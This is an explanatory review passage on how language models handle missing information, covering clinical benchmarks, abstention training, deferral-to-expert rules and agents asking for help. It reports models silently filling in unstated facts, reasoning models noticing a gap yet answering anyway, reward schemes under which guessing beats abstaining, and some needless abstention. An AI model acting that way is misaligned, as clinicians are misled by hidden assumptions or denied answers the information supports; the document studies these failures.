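An incomplete description can still contain enough information to answer the question. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise this, using clinical scoring systems that add up points and compare the total with a threshold.

CHADS₂, for example, estimates stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over each add one point, and a previous stroke or transient ischaemic attack (mini-stroke) adds two. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

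Let S_min be the lowest total the patient could have given the known items, S_max the highest, and T the threshold. The case is decidable if S_min ≥ T or S_max < T, because the missing items cannot change the classification. It is undecidable if S_min < T ≤ S_max. Here are four invented patients:

| Known | Missing | S_min | S_max | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 80, high blood pressure, no diabetes | Heart failure, previous stroke | 2 | 5 | High risk |
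| Aged 60, no high blood pressure, diabetes or stroke | Heart failure | 0 | 1 | Not high risk |
| Aged 80, no high blood pressure, diabetes or heart failure | Previous stroke | 1 | 3 | Unable to determine |
| Aged 60, no heart failure or stroke | High blood pressure, diabetes | 0 | 2 | Unable to determine |

For the last patient, neither missing item could reach the threshold alone, but the two together could.

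A physician wrote 188 cases based on 16 widely used clinical scores. About a third of the cases were complete, a third lacked some information but could still be classified, and a third lacked information needed to classify them. The models had to say whether the patient met the score's criterion, did not meet it, or could not be classified. To separate reasoning errors from gaps in knowledge, the researchers first asked each model to explain every score, then tested it only on the scores it explained correctly.

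The models were right in 95% to 100% of cases when they had complete information and a basic prompt. The table shows their accuracy when information was missing. The cautious prompt instructed the model to reason step by step and to choose "unable to determine" if it was uncertain.

| Model | Decidable, basic prompt | Decidable, cautious prompt | Undecidable, basic prompt | Undecidable, cautious prompt |
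|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 83% | 9% | 30% |
| o3-pro | 97% | 97% | 39% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 77% | 58% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 98% | 53% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 95% | 60% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 83% | 74% | 64% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 93% | 41% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74% | 74% | 52% | 65% |

In a February 2026 preprint with 94 cases, Watanabe and colleagues reported a range of 11% to 64% on undecidable cases with the basic prompt. Doubling the number of cases barely changed that range.

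Models erred mainly by filling in missing values. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, this caused 186 of the 245 errors, or 75.9% (81.6% in the preprint). Most often, a model treated a finding that the description did not mention as absent. In another 16.7% of errors, it either gave up because something was missing or chose the more severe classification as a precaution. Accuracy on undecidable cases was 32% for scores with more than five items and 59% for shorter scores.

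Filling in a likely value is sometimes reasonable. A doctor who has to act immediately would weigh the probability of a previous stroke, as in the threshold model, whereas the benchmark treats a 1% chance the same as a 50% chance. But if a language model assumes there was no stroke without saying so, a doctor who could have checked may not know to.

For a fixed score, a hospital could avoid relying on the model's judgment by having the model mark each item as present, absent or not stated. Ordinary software would then calculate S_min and S_max. This would still fail if the model marked unmentioned items as absent, but staff could check its entries against the text.

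### Why a warning to be careful achieves little

Averaged over the eight models, the cautious prompt raised accuracy on undecidable cases from 47% to 55%. Most of the gain came from step-by-step reasoning, which raised accuracy to 53% without the warning. Accuracy on decidable cases fell from 87% to 86%.

A warning makes a model more willing to abstain but does not help it distinguish decidable cases from undecidable ones. A model that abstained whenever anything was missing would get every undecidable case right and every decidable one wrong. The warning moved Llama 4 Maverick toward this pattern, with a gain of 11 points on undecidable cases and a loss of 9 on decidable ones, while GPT-5.2 gained 21 and lost 7. The other six models lost nothing on decidable cases, but none gained more than 13 points on undecidable ones.

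Watanabe and colleagues' data only weakly support their claim that reducing premature conclusions inevitably increases unnecessary abstention. Across models and prompts, the correlation between the two kinds of accuracy was −0.45 in the preprint, which was statistically significant, but −0.35 with the larger set of cases, which was not (p = 0.097). The trade-off is unavoidable only if a model's ability to tell the cases apart stays the same.

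Showing models worked examples improved their accuracy when information was missing, but someone has to write those examples for each score, and a patient or trainee may not know which items matter. Asking each model to check its own answer in a separate session did not help with undecidable cases.

### Answering anyway

A model that notices that information is missing still has to act on that. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone, and who asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A good reply would ask for the weight or explain that the dose depends on it.

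AbstentionBench tested 20 models on 20 data sets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lacked necessary details, while others had false premises or no known answer. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall was almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer but close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old.

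Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, usually on questions whose answers a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this training made abstention worse in two models, which abstained 24% less on average than the versions they were built from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects of much of the training. Letting one of the models reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions but left its abstention unchanged or worse.

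The likely reason is the reward. If a correct answer earns a point and anything else earns nothing, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in six pairs of models, including versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The models without reasoning training abstained more reliably.

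A reasoning model may express doubts while it works and then leave them out of its answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this in two open-weight models using mathematics, science, history and medical questions. Another language model judged from the reasoning whether each model had recognised that information was missing. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B recognised the gap in 45% of unanswerable questions but abstained on 19%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 53% and 21%. Both models still answered about 60% of the questions in which they had recognised a gap.

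A system could search the model's reasoning for such doubts and withhold the answer whenever it found one. But Kirichenko and colleagues found that counting these doubts as abstentions also flagged more answerable questions, especially for a model trained to question itself.

### Results on newer models

In *When Confidence Fails* (August 2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option in each with one stating that the information was insufficient. GPT-4o chose the new option for 38% of questions and GPT-5 for 19%. However, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 19% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o.

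This is weak evidence about missing clinical information, because the researchers removed the correct answer option and left the clinical details intact. A model could have enough information to work out the correct answer and reasonably respond that it was not among the options.

In a second experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues kept the correct option and added warnings that clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest warning lowered GPT-5's average confidence only from 80.9% to 79.8%, and GPT-4o's from 90.9% to 89.5%. The questions were unchanged and the models' accuracy hardly moved, so there was little reason for their confidence to fall, though the researchers treat the small drop as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

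Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives example sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new sentences. The researchers made two incomplete versions of each puzzle, one without a randomly chosen example and one without the example that the most questions appeared to depend on. They told the models to use only the examples and to write "N/A" for any question they could not answer.

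Across the 106 damaged versions, the deletions led Claude to abstain on 21 additional puzzles, Gemini on 2 and GPT-5.4 on none. Claude's abstentions were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so they were not related to how much damage the deletion had done.

These counts overstate the failure, because many random deletions removed nothing essential. The researchers considered a question unanswerable if it needed a word that appeared only in the deleted example, but a model might work out that word from its parts or remember the published solution. After one targeted deletion, Gemini's score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90%.

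The models rarely abstained when solving damaged puzzles themselves, but they recognised the damage more often when the researchers gave them the original puzzle and its answers and asked directly whether the damaged version was still solvable. Of the 46 puzzles that had lost an apparently essential example, GPT-5.4 classified 50% as unsolvable, Claude 61% and Gemini 72%.

### Asking what is missing

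One remedy is to ask a model what information is missing before asking whether the text is sufficient. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, do this in three steps:

1. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, states five times what information is missing. Its answers vary from one attempt to the next.
2. The system picks the statement closest in meaning to the others.
3. A stronger model, GPT-4o, searches the text for the supposedly missing information. If it finds the information, the system classifies the text as sufficient. Otherwise, it classifies the text as insufficient.

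The last step catches gaps that the small model invented. The table compares the method with asking GPT-4o directly whether the text is sufficient.

| Questions | Direct question | Identify, then verify | Identify, then verify strictly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue-Full, which needs several facts | 59.5% | 72.1% | Not reported |
| BBC news | 63.9% | 78.8% | Not reported |
| SQuAD v2 | 82.9% | 69.5% | 84.1% |
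| FaithEval | 78.1% | 57.6% | 90.2% |

The method did worse on SQuAD v2 and FaithEval until Jain and Garimella made the check accept only explicit statements. Originally, GPT-4o also accepted reasonable inferences. For a question about when a chief executive would resign, for example, it accepted "next year", but the benchmark required a date.

How strict the check should be depends on the use. For blood thinners, a hospital would want the strict check, because asking the patient is easy and a wrong guess is dangerous. The method also names the missing fact, so the doctor knows what to ask.

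A simpler prompt can also help a model abstain when it detects that information is missing. Gu and colleagues instructed their two models to check first whether they had all the necessary information, and to say if any was missing. This raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 19% to 53% for the DeepSeek model and from 21% to 66% for Qwen3, but reduced the share of answerable questions answered correctly by about three percentage points.

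### Training models to abstain

Gu and colleagues' own method, Judge-Then-Solve, trains a model to decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. If the model decides it isn't, it must stop and say so. They first trained models on 1,091 examples in this format, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, appropriate abstention, and consistency between the initial judgment and the final response. The plain reinforcement learning in the table rewards only the outcome.

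| Model and method | Gaps recognised | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek, plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3, prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
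| Qwen3, plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

After this training, both models abstained almost every time they recognised a gap. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the models did not notice the gap, which still happened on 27% of unanswerable questions for Qwen3. For that model, the training improved only modestly on the prompt.

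The training also lowered each original model's accuracy on answerable questions by four or five percentage points. If giving an unsupported answer is as harmful as losing a correct one, the training is worthwhile when more than about 7% of questions lack necessary information.

The reward determines how sure a model should be before it abstains. In this training, a correct answer or an appropriate abstention earned 1 point, an unnecessary abstention lost 1, and a wrong or unsupported answer earned nothing. Suppose a model estimates a probability q that information is missing, and would certainly answer correctly if nothing were missing. Ignoring the other parts of the reward, abstaining earns q − (1 − q) points on average, and answering earns 1 − q. Abstaining is therefore better only when q is above two thirds, which is a high threshold for a medical system. Deducting 7 points for each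 unsupported answer would lower the threshold to one fifth.

Tsvilodub and colleagues proposed a different reward in September 2026. They had found that models often mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on. Their reward, called SURE, penalises reasoning after that point:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × share of the reasoning after the gap is first mentioned

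Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or an appropriate abstention, and 0 otherwise. If a model first mentions the gap in sentence 10 and abstains after 40 sentences, it scores 1 − 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.625. If it abstains immediately after sentence 10, it scores 1.

Training improved abstention by 14.7% on average across four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Phi-4, Nemotron and DeepSeek families. It also made reasoning 44% shorter, but accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 percentage points. A general penalty for long responses shortened reasoning further but reduced accuracy by 9 points.

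Rewarding accuracy alone also improved abstention, but accuracy on answerable questions fell by 2 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on unanswerable questions, while the efficiency reward may mainly save computing time. Neither SURE nor Judge-Then-Solve has results on large frontier models, so it is unknown how much those models would gain.

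## Rules for escalating a decision to a person

When a model abstains, somebody still has to decide what to do. Hospital wards escalate care when a patient's early warning score reaches a set threshold. Most escalation rules for predictive models work similarly, but use the model's confidence instead of a score.

### Chow's rule and selective prediction

C. Chow published the classic rule in 1970. It assumes that a wrong prediction costs 1, a correct one costs nothing, and handing the case over costs a fixed amount c. If p_max is the probability of the most likely class, the expected cost of predicting is 1 − p_max. The system should hand the case over when that is at least c, or equivalently when:

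p_max ≤ 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that, with a yes-or-no outcome, this means handing a person every case where the probability of a yes is between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the person decides every case between 20% and 80%, and the model decides the rest.

A developer who cannot assign a loss to handing over a case can use selective prediction instead. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines its two measures: coverage, the share of cases that the model decides, and selective risk, the model's average loss on those cases. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the model gets the lowest selective risk at a given coverage by deciding the cases with the lowest expected loss given their inputs.

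When a model hands more cases to a person, it usually has a lower error rate on the cases it keeps. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD activity* tested this on 412 retinal examinations of patients with an eye disease that doctors treat with injections. The system made 61 errors when it decided every case. Handing over the 89 examinations with an injection probability between 20% and 80% removed 36 of those errors, so the error rate fell from 14.8% across all cases to 7.7% among those the system kept. The system was wrong in 40% of the cases it handed over, so its confidence was a useful guide to which cases to escalate. But among the cases it kept, it still missed 17% of those that needed an injection.

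The cases a model keeps may also be the easy ones. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, accuracy on gastrointestinal images rose from 68% to 85% when the model kept only the quarter it was most confident about. Most of the gain came from recognising normal images. The model still missed 39% of the abnormal images in that quarter, and reviewers were left with most of the work of finding abnormalities.

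### Two patients that a confidence rule gets wrong

Suppose one bleeding patient has a 14% risk of needing urgent intervention, and the record does not show whether they take blood thinners. Another has a 50% risk, and their record contains every relevant fact. Under Chow's rule with c at 0.2, the second patient goes to a doctor and the model handles the first. Yet asking about blood thinners would be worth 0.40 for the first patient and nothing for the second, because the hospital should admit the second patient anyway and the doctor has nothing to add.

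Even when an escalation rule uses the actual losses, it needs an estimate of how much escalation would improve the decision. Admission is the best action for both patients, with an expected loss of 0.86 for the first and 0.50 for the second, so a rule that escalates the higher loss picks the right patient. But a third patient with a 14% risk and a complete record also has an expected loss of 0.86, and escalating that case achieves nothing because no answer from a person would reduce the loss.

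### Learning to defer

One way to get this estimate is to compare the model with the person who would take over. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call this learning to defer. Their system has a model that receives X and a decision-maker who has both X and some further information Z. For each case, s is 1 if the system defers and 0 if the model decides. Training minimises the average of:

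(1 − s) × model's loss + s × decision-maker's loss

Madras and colleagues prove that learning when to defer to a decision-maker is equivalent to learning with a fixed penalty for each case the model passes on, if the decision-maker's expected loss is the same for every case. In practice, decision-makers are better at some cases than others. For example, a model may be unsure about melanomas that lack pigment, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide.

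Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when all errors are equally costly. The system should defer when:

p_max ≤ P(expert is right | X = x)

One method trains a system on the inputs, the outcome and the expert's decision for each past case. It adds "defer" to the list of possible answers and treats it as correct whenever the expert was right, so the system learns how often experts were right on similar records. If doctors who talk to their patients do unusually well on one kind of record, the system will tend to defer such cases, even though nobody wrote down what the patients said.

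*Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) points out that without the experts' extra information, a system can only look for inputs on which an expert should be more accurate. Such a system cannot tell which individual patients take blood thinners, but it can send all patients with a certain kind of record to a doctor who will ask.

Whether a trained rule defers to a person depends on the losses used in training. In the bleeding example, a doctor who admits exactly the patients on blood thinners is no more accurate than a model that sends everyone home, so a rule trained for accuracy won't defer to the doctor if deferral carries any penalty. With a loss of 9 for a missed bleed and 1 for an unnecessary admission, deferring to that doctor lowers the average loss by 0.40 per patient. Mozannar and Sontag's general formula allows unequal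 losses, but much of their analysis gives all errors the same loss.

Madras and colleagues tested their method with simulated decision-makers. In one test of predicting whether defendants would reoffend, the decision-maker had extra information, but the researchers had reversed 30% of its decisions about younger defendants at random. This made the decision-maker less accurate overall than the model. The system learned to defer to the decision-maker more often for older defendants, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone. The test was generous, however, because the extra information was whether the defendant had reoffended violently, which reveals part of the answer.

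Mozannar and Sontag recommend training the model and the deferral rule together, so that a simple model can specialise in cases the expert handles badly. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that such a model is weakest on the cases it is trained to hand over. If the experts are off duty, it has to decide those cases itself. A hospital whose night staffing varies would be safer with a model trained on all patients.

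### Asking for a fact instead of handing over the decision

Deferral gives the whole decision to either the model or the person, which can ignore information that only the other has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four equally likely diagnoses. The model receives one yes-or-no feature, such as a pattern in the vital signs, and the expert sees another, such as something in the patient's history.

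| | Expert's feature is 0 | Expert's feature is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's feature is 0 | Diagnosis A | Diagnosis C |
| Model's feature is 1 | Diagnosis B | Diagnosis D |

If the model's feature is 0, the diagnosis is A or C, and the model can only guess. The expert sees only the other feature, which also leaves two possible diagnoses. Each is right half the time, so a deferral rule that uses the model's feature to choose between them is also right half the time. If the expert reports their feature to the model instead of making the diagnosis, the answer is always right.

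Their alternative, learning to ask, trains a second model that receives the original inputs plus the expert's contribution. This can be a test result, a written note or the expert's own prediction. The best rule is to ask when:

expected loss from the inputs alone − expected loss with the expert's contribution > τ

The threshold τ depends on the share of cases staff can answer questions about. If they can answer questions about 10% of cases, τ is the gain that only 10% of cases exceed. The gain is 0.40 for the bleeding patient with a 14% risk and zero for the patient with a 50% risk and a complete record, so the rule correctly ranks the bleeding patient higher.

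The gain in this formula is the value of information, so estimating it requires past cases that record what the experts contributed. Learning to defer requires only their decisions. Asking is therefore better when someone can name the missing fact and has collected it before, while deferral is more useful when doctors know something that nobody has managed to specify.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) applies the distinction to language models that handle incomplete clinical cases. It found differences between models that a single measure of abstention does not show. The cases were synthetic and had no clinically validated labels for when deferral was appropriate, so the study could not count a deferral as correct.

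### Deferring now or one step later

Patients often need a series of decisions, and an early mistake may do its harm much later. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, consider a program that recommends treatments and can defer to an expert at any step. Their method compares deferring now with deferring one step later:

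1. Use past records to estimate how patients' conditions change after each treatment. Draw many plausible versions of these estimates, to reflect the limited data.
2. Start with the last decision and work backwards.
3. For each state a patient could be in, calculate the expected future reward if the expert acts now and if the program acts now. In both cases, assume that the system follows its current deferral rule afterwards.
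4. Subtract a cost c from the reward for deferring now.
5. Count the share of versions in which deferring now is still better. Defer if this share exceeds a threshold τ.

The last two steps amount to the rule:

P(value if the program acts now < value if the expert acts now − c) > τ

If the advantage of deferring now exceeds c in 70 of 100 versions, the system defers when τ is 0.5 but lets the program continue when τ is 0.8. A hospital could set c lower in intensive care, where a late handover is more dangerous, than in chronic care.

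Joshi and colleagues tested the method on an artificial problem, a diabetes simulator, and the records of 32,960 people with HIV. The table shows the estimated long-term reward, where higher is better. The scales differ between columns.

| | Artificial problem | Diabetes | HIV, first case study | HIV, second case study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Expert alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
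| Madras and colleagues' method | 5.7 | 35.4 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Sequential deferral | 8.0 | 36.9 | 14.8 | 8.8 |
| Share of decisions deferred by the sequential method | 51% | 40% | 34% | 46% |

In the artificial problem, the program's mistakes make a harmful state more likely several steps later. A version that considered only the immediate reward deferred after the patient had reached that state, whereas the full method deferred beforehand. Looking ahead mattered much less for diabetes, where insulin acts quickly, and the immediate-reward version scored 36.8.

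The sequential method did better than the expert alone in three of the four tests. In the first HIV study, the difference was within the margin of error. No human expert made decisions during these tests. For diabetes, the "expert" was another learned program, and in the HIV studies, it was a drug therapy taken from guidelines or suggested by clinicians.

The method also assumes that the program observes the patient's full state. Its many versions allow for limited data, but not for a fact missing from every record. Suppose doctors have admitted every bleeding patient who takes blood thinners and sent the others home, but the records don't show who takes them. In those records, the average loss is 0.50 for admitted patients and 0.45 for those sent home. A one-step version of the method would estimate a loss of 0.45 for a program that sends everyone home, compared with 0.46 for the doctors,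 and would never defer. The program's true loss is 1.26. More records would reduce the uncertainty around the wrong estimate without correcting it, as with the hidden confounding in the sepsis data.

### What the reviewer needs

If a doctor receives the 14% patient's record with a note that the model has low confidence, the doctor has the same information as the model. Escalation helps only if the doctor already knows whether the patient takes blood thinners or can find out in time. The note should therefore identify the missing fact and how it would change the decision. For example, it could read, "The record does not show whether this patient takes blood thinners. Admit if yes, consider discharge if no."

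In a house-price experiment by Holstein and colleagues, participants saw eight features of each house and the prediction of a model that had received only five of them. Without the other three, the model's accuracy was 70% instead of 81%. One group got no prompt about the missing features, another got one prompt at the start, and a third got that prompt plus a reminder with every house.

On average, participants' predictions were closer to the true price than the model's.

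| Prompts | Average improvement over the model |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| One at the start | $15,560 |
| One at the start and one with every house | $20,226 |

Neither a single prompt nor repeated reminders significantly improved accuracy overall. The single prompt made people with less experience of house prices less accurate, perhaps because it encouraged them to adjust the model's predictions without reminding them which features to adjust for. Repeated reminders appeared to prevent this. They also led experienced participants, some of whom had been ignoring the model, to combine its predictions with the missing features.

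The experiment probably understates the value of naming a missing fact. All the participants could see the missing features in a list of eight, and about 80% mentioned using at least one of them. A doctor reading a long record may not notice that the medication list is absent, and has to ask for it once they do. The reminders also did not explain how much each feature mattered, which less experienced people would have needed most.

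Cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for the reviewer. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI model shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations where the AI system was less certain. They saw the same images as the system, so a handover added a second opinion but no new facts. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, reports that AI alone would make 19% of the recall decisions under this scheme, although most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. The lead researcher suggested that radiologists could also review the cases that AI would recall.

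### An evaluation with real radiologists' readings

Most studies of deferral simulate the experts, but Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without an AI system's suggestions. They compared ordinary deferral with a version that could also choose whether to show the radiologist the suggestions.

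| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI suggestions | 92.3% |
| Ordinary deferral | 92.0% |
| Deferral with a choice of whether to show suggestions | 97.5% |

The last system passed 38% of cases to radiologists. Its advantage suggests that a deferral system should decide what to show the reviewer as well as when to involve one. But the data set was small, and because different radiologists had read different images, Sun and colleagues combined their answers and treated them as one reader's. The gain also appeared on two larger data sets, but for those the researchers simulated both the AI system's answers and the effect of its suggestions.

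The best version did just as well when it was given only the condition, one of 14, as when it was also given the AI system's output. Adding the image did not help. This version had apparently learned whom to rely on for each condition, which is useful but does not identify the patients whose X-rays lack important information. The study was also retrospective, so it did not test what happens when reviewers are busy.

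AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study by Elías-Cabot and colleagues of 31,301 women in live breast screening. An AI system classified low-risk mammograms as normal, and radiologists read the rest twice with its support. This found more cancers with less work than standard double reading. The approach escalates by risk instead of confidence, so radiologists still read clearly abnormal images.

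### When reviewers are busy

Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents*, cite research on surgical wards where staff typically took more than 100 minutes to acknowledge an alert. They propose showing staff how long concern about a patient has been rising, so that staff can see an alert coming. They tested this only on synthetic cases, and no staff took part.

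A fixed confidence threshold ignores the delay that each deferred case adds to the experts' queue. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a language model that can answer a question itself or queue it for experts. The model should defer only when the expected loss from its own error exceeds the added burden of reviewing one more case, which includes the expert's time and the extra waiting.

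In the simplest version, the experts complete one review in each period with probability μ, and waiting costs h per case per period. If b cases are already waiting and no more arrive, adding another increases the total waiting cost by:

h × (b + 1) / μ

If h is 0.02 and μ is 0.5, the extra loss is 0.04 when the queue is empty and 0.40 when nine cases are waiting. A loss of 0.40 would cancel the entire benefit of asking about blood thinners. If more cases are likely to arrive, each may also delay those behind it.

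Saketos and colleagues tested their method with Qwen language models on mathematics and medical exam questions. Taking the queue into account was essential when questions arrived faster than experts could answer them, but made no difference otherwise. The analysis assumes that experts are always right, so a review prevents all the expected error. But for the bleeding patients, a loss of 0.46 remains even after the doctor learns who takes blood thinners. A hospital should therefore compare the burden of review with the 0.40 reduction in loss it would bring, not the full 0.86.

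Reviewers' time is also better spent on cases that differ in ways the model's inputs don't capture. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies social media platforms, where reviewers can check only a tiny share of posts. Platforms often send them the posts whose estimated harmfulness is close to the threshold for removal. The paper shows that reviewing a type of post further from the threshold can be better if those posts vary more in harmfulness. Its rule admits a post for review when the expected loss from relying on the model outweighs the congestion the review would add, so the expected loss needed for admission rises as the queue grows.

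If several reviewers are available, the system also has to choose between them. Alves and colleagues estimate each reviewer's chance of being right on each case, then assign cases to minimise total expected cost within each reviewer's workload limit. In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, this reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

### A worked escalation rule

The following rule combines these considerations. It escalates a case when this net benefit is above zero:

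net benefit = q × V − r − d − k

- V is the value of the missing fact, such as 0.40 for blood thinners.
- q is the chance that the reviewer has the fact or can obtain it in time.
- r is the cost of the reviewer's effort.
- d is the expected harm from delay.
- k is the benefit lost because the reviewer has less time for other cases.

Suppose the reviewer's effort is valued at 0.04 units and each hour of delay does 0.1 units of harm to a patient who needs intervention, so d is 0.1p per hour for a patient with risk p. This slightly overstates the harm, because some of these patients would have gone home without a review. On a quiet shift, the wait is one hour and the reviewer has time for every case, so k is zero. On a busy shift, the wait is four hours and each review displaces another worth 0.15.

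| Patient | V | q | Net benefit, quiet shift | Net benefit, busy shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% risk, blood thinners not recorded | 0.40 | 90% | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 7.25% risk, blood thinners not recorded | 0.20 | 90% | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| 14% risk, blood thinners not recorded, patient confused and family unreachable | 0.40 | 25% | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| 14% risk, only family history not recorded | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | −0.25 |
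| 50% risk, nothing relevant missing | 0 | – | −0.09 | −0.39 |

The rule escalates the first three patients on a quiet shift but only the first on a busy one. It never escalates the patient with a 50% risk, whom a confidence rule would escalate first.

The second patient shows why asking a question and handing over the decision should be separate options. On a busy shift, the rule would send this patient home without a review, although one in twenty such patients takes blood thinners. If a receptionist can ask the question without a queue, and asking reduces the benefit by 0.01, the net benefit is 0.17 at any time of day. The system should send each question to the person who can answer it with the least effort, and reserve doctors for cases that need their judgment.

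The hospital also has to decide what happens while a question is waiting for an answer. The model would admit the first patient by default, so the main risk of a late answer is an unnecessary night in hospital. It would send the second patient home, so the answer has to arrive before the patient leaves.

When nobody can name the missing fact, the hospital can replace q × V with the average amount by which doctors' decisions reduced the loss on similar past records. Learning-to-defer methods estimate this average, and it has the same weakness as ExpertTest when the decision itself changes the outcome.

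All these estimates need regular checks, and the reviewed cases alone are not enough. Saketos and colleagues note that a system gets no expert feedback on the cases it decides itself, so if it overestimates its accuracy on one type of case, it may stop collecting the evidence that would correct the error. To guard against this, their method treats the model as less accurate than it appears until enough reviews have accumulated. A hospital could also have staff ask about blood thinners in a small random sample of the patients the rule would not escalate.

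## Whether AI agents ask for help when information is missing

The escalation rules so far apply to a model that makes one decision per case. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a database or a command line. Suppose a hospital manager asks an agent for a report on bleeding patients who came back soon after discharge, without defining "soon". The agent may not need a definition until it writes the database query. It can then search the hospital's documents for one, which may not exist, or ask the manager. If it assumes 7 days when the manager meant 30, every count and chart it produces afterwards is wrong.

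### How the value of an answer falls during a task

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this with a simple bound:

value of an answer at step t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's steps so far that depend on the missing fact. If 60% of those steps relied on the 7-day assumption, the manager's answer is worth at most 40% of what it would have been worth at the start.

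The researchers removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks, then supplied it automatically at a chosen point in the run. They set each point as a percentage of the number of steps the model usually took with complete instructions. The table shows how often the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Missing information | Complete from the start | Supplied at 10% | Supplied at 50% | Supplied at 90% | Never supplied |
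|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Data source, short tool-use tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, code repair | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Data source, code repair | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the short tasks, learning the goal halfway through barely helped. Gulati and colleagues conclude that any answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking, but their code-repair results contradict this. In those tasks, even an answer 90% of the way through raised success by 25 points when the goal was missing and 12 points when a data source was missing. Each result covers only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so the exact figures are uncertain.

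When agents could choose to ask for missing information, they often asked late or not at all. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming 50% of the way through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### HiL-Bench: tasks with planted gaps

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask about the right things. It started with 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks that leading models could usually solve. Annotators then planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total.

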